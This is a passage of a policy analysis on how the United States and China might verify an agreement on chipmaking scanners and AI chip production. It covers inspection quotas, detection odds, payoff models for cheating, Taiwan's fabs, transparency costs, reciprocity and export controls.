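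A complete fab for advanced AI chips would be the hardest project to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that covert fabs can't produce such chips today because the plants needed are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. They considered only technical feasibility, and a country might still refuse to let inspectors look. A research scanner, or a few machines making less advanced AI chips at high cost, would be easier to conceal. Insiders could help expose any of these projects, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for checking claims about chip production.

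### Where would a deliberate cheat go?

The calculation above treats u as fixed, but a government planning to cheat could choose its route. If both routes were equally useful, it would choose the one with the lower chance of detection. Assurance would then fall to the smaller of p and q, which is 10% for both sides in the example. Four routine visits to Side B would be enough to provide that 10%, and the other 23 would add nothing.

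In practice, a hidden fab is likely to cost more than an extra scanner in a declared one. Listner and colleagues use a model that takes such differences into account:

expected payoff = gain × (1 − chance of detection) − penalty × chance of detection

Suppose an extra scanner in a declared fab is worth 1 to Side B, while a hidden fab is worth only 0.5 because of its cost. The penalty after detection is 1, q is still 10%, and complying is worth 0.

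| Routine visits to Side B | Payoff from cheating in a declared fab | Payoff from a hidden fab | Better route for a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.35 | Declared fab |
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Either |
| 27 | −0.35 | 0.35 | Hidden fab |

The first 13 visits reduce the profit from cheating, but the next 14 don't because Side B would switch to a hidden fab. Side A could remove the profit from both routes by raising q to a third and making 20 routine visits. A penalty of 4.5 would also work, with only eight routine visits. Negotiators could therefore spend less time arguing over quotas if they agreed on a severe penalty that both sides found credible.

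### Four ways to divide the visits

Equal quotas are the easiest design to explain at home, because neither government accepts more visits than the other. Inspectors could also do better than choosing sites at random. If only 12 of Side B's sites had the equipment to make AI chips, visiting eight of those 12 would restore the 67% chance of detection. Side B could respond by moving a lithography machine to one of the other 28 sites, although it would also have to move or buy the equipment used with the machine.

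Quotas that grow with the number of declared sites, as in the CFE treaty, would even out the chances of inspection only at those sites. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a site. SemiAnalysis reports that an automated track carries wafers between two SMIC fabs, so the two work as one continuous cleanroom. Counting them as one site would reduce China's quota slightly. Inspectors would lose little if they could see both buildings on one visit, but they could miss a machine if the rules allowed them into only one.

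Another design would track scanners from the factory. Dutch and Japanese records would cover imported machines, and inspectors would count new ones as they left every toolmaker in the United States and China. This could help reveal hidden fabs, since they need scanners too. If the records gave inspectors an independent 50% chance of noticing missing machines, q would rise from 10% to 55%, enough to close the gap between Side A and Side B. But inspectors would learn little from the records about a secret toolmaker such as the Shenzhen laboratory, except through any imported parts it used.

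Equal challenge rights would let each side inspect wherever it had the most doubt. Suppose each side gets 12 visits a year to divide between declared sites and suspicious buildings. Each has a list of ten suspicious buildings, and a hidden site would have an 80% chance of being on it. A side that wanted to cheat would do so wherever it was less likely to be caught, so inspectors should divide their visits to make cheating at a declared site about as risky as cheating at a hidden one.

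| Side under inspection | Routine visits | Challenge inspections | Chance at a declared site | Chance at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 6 | 6 | 50% | 48% |
| Side B | 9 | 3 | 23% | 24% |

Side B would still be about twice as likely to catch Side A as Side A would be to catch Side B. Side A would need about 25 visits, 19 of them routine, to match Side B's chance of detection. But both sides would do better than with routine visits alone, which would have only a 10% chance of finding a hidden site. Challenge inspections would be much less useful to a side whose intelligence agencies couldn't narrow their suspicions to a list of ten buildings.

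Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty that the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. That would fit this design because each government would follow up its own doubts. Both countries have accepted challenge inspections in principle under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. But no member had requested one by 2025, and American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If both sides kept a similar right under an agreement on scanners, the agreement would need to attach a consequence to each refusal, such as extra routine visits.

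| Design | Equal rights | Equal burden | Equal assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Yes | Same number of visits, but more per site for Side A | No |
| Quotas scaled to declared sites | Same formula for both | No, Side B accepts more visits | Roughly, at declared sites |
| Supplier records and toolmaker inspections | Same rules, but few American toolmakers to inspect | Mostly on China's toolmakers | Better for known makers, weak against secret ones |
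| Equal challenge rights | Yes | Depends on where each side looks | Depends on each side's intelligence |

A combination of these designs would probably work better than any one alone. Supplier records could cover most of the imported machines, toolmaker inspections could cover China's new ones, and a small quota of challenge inspections could cover suspicious sites. A modest quota of routine inspections would check that declared machines had stayed in place.

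### What about the fabs in Taiwan?

None of these designs would reassure Beijing much if it covered only scanners on American soil. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to the notes to a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk. Most AI chips, according to the same notes, are made with versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run.

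Adding Taiwanese fabs would bring the two sides' inspection quotas closer together. Suppose Side A's companies rely on six fabs in a third territory, and Side A adds these to its list. Eight random visits to 18 sites would give Side B a 44% chance of finding a single violation, down from 67%, and Side B would need 12 visits to return to 67%. The quotas for equal assurance would then be 12 and 27, instead of eight and 27.

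The hardest part would be deciding who carried out the inspections. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to admit Chinese government inspectors to its most valuable factories, while Beijing would object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA, however, still inspects nuclear material in Taiwan, even though its board stopped recognising Taipei as China's representative in 1971. A neutral inspectorate could work under a similar arrangement, counting scanners in Taiwan and checking how many AI chips the fabs made for American companies.

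Taiwan could reasonably object to inspections under an agreement it hadn't helped to write. Washington would probably have to give Taiwan a say in the rules and promise not to report confidential production data to Beijing. Washington would also have its own reason to want better records in Taiwan, since they could reveal Chinese purchases as well as American ones. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other companies despite American restrictions.

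If Taiwan refused inspections, Dutch and Japanese export records could still show how many scanners had gone there. China could use those records to estimate Taiwan's capacity, but not to separate chips for American companies from the rest. China might then ask for a lower limit on chips made in the United States, which Washington would find hard to accept because US production is still small.

### How much openness could each side afford?

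Better inspection usually means showing the inspectors more. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason why arms control is so rare. In their model, an agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the first requirement for a side that might cheat is:

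(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a project that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit that the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward and later withdraw. G is the gain from a successful project, and k is its cost. If λ is 0.2, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 20, τ must be at least 13%. If the gain doubles to 40, τ must be at least 63%.

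The model assumes that the other side learns immediately when a project succeeds. That is reasonable for a government that wants to use a new weapon as a threat, but a hidden fab could supply chips for years without anyone announcing it. The requirement for scanners would therefore be stricter than the model's.

Security needs limit how much access each side can allow. If Side A needed a 63% chance of detection, but Side B could safely allow only enough access for 50%, no inspection agreement would satisfy both. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

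Some features of scanners make the conflict milder. Coe and Vaynman contrast large warships with aircraft in the negotiations between the world wars. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, so governments limited battleships without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed intrusive inspections, and no agreement followed. Scanners are large and slow to install, like warships, but like aircraft factories they can switch products, from ordinary chips to AI chips. An agreement that only counted machines would therefore need less access than one that also restricted what they printed, but it would do less to separate AI chips from the ordinary ones that neither country wants to restrict. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) find this dilemma in almost all technology.

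### Would a declaration reveal weaknesses or targets?

Governments have refused inspections for fear of exposing their weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain's navy feared that inspectors would find dangerously low stocks of war material, and the minister in charge spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If the shortage had been revealed, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials also worried that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about US defences in the Philippines, according to Coe and Vaynman.

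China might not want to reveal how many of its scanners are waiting for spare parts or producing mostly faulty chips, and the United States might not want to reveal how much of its production depends on a few machines. But a basic count of scanners would add little to what ASML's sales records already show. An agreement could protect the more sensitive information by counting every complete scanner, whether or not it worked, and leaving repair records and failure rates out of the declaration. The production ceiling calculated from this count would be less accurate, but neither side would have to show how well its fabs were running.

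An official list of sites could also help an enemy choose targets. Coe and Vaynman use this concern to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran allowed close inspection of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Listing large commercial fabs is less risky, because their addresses are public and satellites can already see them. Research laboratories and fabs with military customers are harder cases, because declaring them might give an adversary its first reliable evidence of what is inside.

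The parties could keep those locations secret until an inspection. Each would write an entry for every site, add a long random number to it and publish the result's cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the full entry can calculate but that is impractical to reverse. Inspectors would choose a code, and the owner would have to reveal the matching entry and admit them. With eight visits a year, Side B would reveal only eight of its 40 locations in the first year. It could not change the others undetected, because the new entries would not match the published codes.

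This system would make it harder to compare the full list with satellite images. If Side A suspected a building, it could ask Side B to reveal the entry for that address. A building without an entry would become a candidate for a challenge inspection. Enough requests would reveal the whole list, so the agreement would need to limit them.

### What would China gain by opening its toolmakers?

China's most useful concession to Washington would be access to Aishengna and other Chinese toolmakers, whose machines don't appear in foreign sales records. China would have good reasons to refuse. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* presents Beijing's quota for domestic fab equipment as part of a wider effort to depend less on American technology. Foreign inspectors might expose weak points in that effort, such as the parts the toolmakers still import.

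Trading one visit for another would be a poor bargain for China because the United States has no equivalent scanner industry. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, calls an exchange of equal value between particular partners "specific reciprocity". In "diffuse reciprocity", partners measure value less strictly and rely more on a shared sense of obligation. He thinks neither is a perfect formula for cooperation. Keohane based the distinction partly on sociologist Peter Blau's account of economic exchange, in which partners specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. The United States and China trust each other too little to leave the terms vague, so they would need to specify the different kinds of benefit each would provide.

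A guaranteed supply of spare parts might be the most valuable thing China could get in return. In the previous section's scenario, a fleet of 300 immersion machines that lost 20% of its working machines each year would have 98 left after five years. Steady supplies could prevent most of those 202 losses, while Aishengna, at 20 machines a year, would build only 100 in the same period. The guarantee would be worth much less if China expected the Netherlands to keep servicing its machines anyway. The MATCH Act would make the guarantee more valuable to China but harder for Washington to give.

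China could also ask for access to Cymer, Substrate and xLight, for a limit on American companies' purchases of AI chips from Taiwan, and for a promise of no penalty for declaring the Shenzhen prototype. Washington would give up little by making that promise if its intelligence agencies already knew about the machine. Access to Substrate would be a more equal exchange, because the company is also trying to replace foreign scanners. Its owners would probably resist for the same reasons as Aishengna's owners.

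*Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) describes a strict pattern of reciprocity in which both sides demand concessions of equal value and make each concession conditional on the other. The United States and China could drop the demand for equal value but keep the concessions conditional. For example, China could open Aishengna's assembly plant to inspectors for three months, the suppliers could deliver parts for the next three, and both could repeat the exchange. If either side stopped, neither would lose much more than one delivery or one round of inspections.

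Inspectors could also learn less than China might fear by standing at the plant's exit and recording the serial number, type and destination of each new scanner, without seeing its design or who supplied its parts. They would miss machines that left by another exit, so they would need to check the building's doors and occasionally go inside. China would also want to be sure that the records wouldn't help the United States tighten its export controls, since American lawmakers have used ASML's sales data for that purpose. A neutral office could hold the records and report only mismatches.

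### Could Washington keep its export controls?

Chinese negotiators could object that export controls make reciprocity meaningless. The United States would be asking to inspect China's scanners while trying to stop China from buying or repairing them. Anything it learned from the inspections might also make its next restrictions more effective.

The best American reply is that arms control and export controls have coexisted before. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom, and continued to do so while American and Soviet inspectors checked missiles under the INF Treaty. But the Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the embargo didn't directly limit how many it could keep running. China still depends on foreign parts for most of its immersion scanners, so export controls could directly limit how many of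 them it keeps running.

Published proposals don't settle the question. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight AI treaty proposals and found that three included fab inspections, two included export controls on fab equipment, and none included both. Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, members would normally refuse to export chipmaking equipment to non-members. If China joined, it could argue that, as a member, it should be able to buy the equipment. The US could reply that China's membership would make large undeclared projects less likely but wouldn't remove other US reasons for restricting military technology.

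American policy advice already combines cooperation with competition. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends expanding electricity supplies to sustain American leadership in AI. These goals are compatible while the two governments are only developing inspection methods, but they would conflict more once China had to decide whether to admit inspectors.

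Washington could probably keep the ban on EUV sales if it allowed parts and servicing for declared immersion machines. China would still be unable to buy the best scanners, but it would lose that support if it left the agreement. If the United States also insisted on cutting off maintenance, it would be asking China to accept inspections of a fleet that Washington was trying to shrink. China would have little reason to agree unless the treaty limited American chip production enough to compensate.

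### Would each side accept?

If China had more sites, it would probably find equal quotas easiest to accept, because they would give the United States a smaller chance of detecting each violation. The United States would prefer quotas proportional to the number of sites in each country, along with access to Chinese toolmakers. Equal rights to request challenge inspections could appeal to both, but each would worry about the other's inspectors entering military or intelligence buildings. The United States gave up a similar proposal for the INF Treaty for that reason.

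Some Americans would reject any of these designs. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants a stable status quo while China and Russia want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman give the strongest reply, which is that an agreement can benefit both sides even if their aims conflict, provided inspectors can detect cheating soon enough for their government to respond. The calculations for hidden sites show how uncertain such detection could be. An agreement would be easier to defend in Washington if the United States kept enough spare chipmaking capacity to respond to a violation.

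In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a July 2026 response to the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement, Friedman doubts that verification can replace trust at all. He points out that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the people who settle disputes, and each other not to use inspections for spying. Supplier records and random checks would reduce the need to trust the first declarations, but no inspection system could remove the other risks. The parties could limit them by starting with a few ordinary fabs and expanding access only if the early visits caused no serious leaks.

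China might see no need for an agreement. Another response to the same plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China expects to fall behind. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other industries, including older types of chips. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, and that the United States might become more interested if China caught up.

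The side with more reason to want a deal on scanners could change within a few years. In 2026 China would gain from a limit on American chip production and a guarantee of parts. By the 2030s it might have a larger domestic industry and less need for either. The United States has less to gain while American companies can buy most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it could want inspections more as Chinese machines stop appearing in foreign sales records. An agreement is most likely if both governments are unsure who will be ahead and fear the result of an unrestricted race.

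The parties would also need a way to settle disputes without ending the agreement. The same critique objects that the AI Futures Project's plan leaves major disagreements to bargaining and threats between leaders. For scanners, the parties could set fixed steps in advance. If a fab refused to open a room, for example, it might have two days to offer another way to show what was inside. If it still refused, the other side could carry out three extra inspections, and a second refusal within a year would stop deliveries of spare parts. The United States doesn't depend on China for its scanner parts, so China would need a different penalty for an American refusal, perhaps a temporary cut in the number of AI chips that American companies could buy from Taiwan. Washington would have to agree to that penalty before inspections began.
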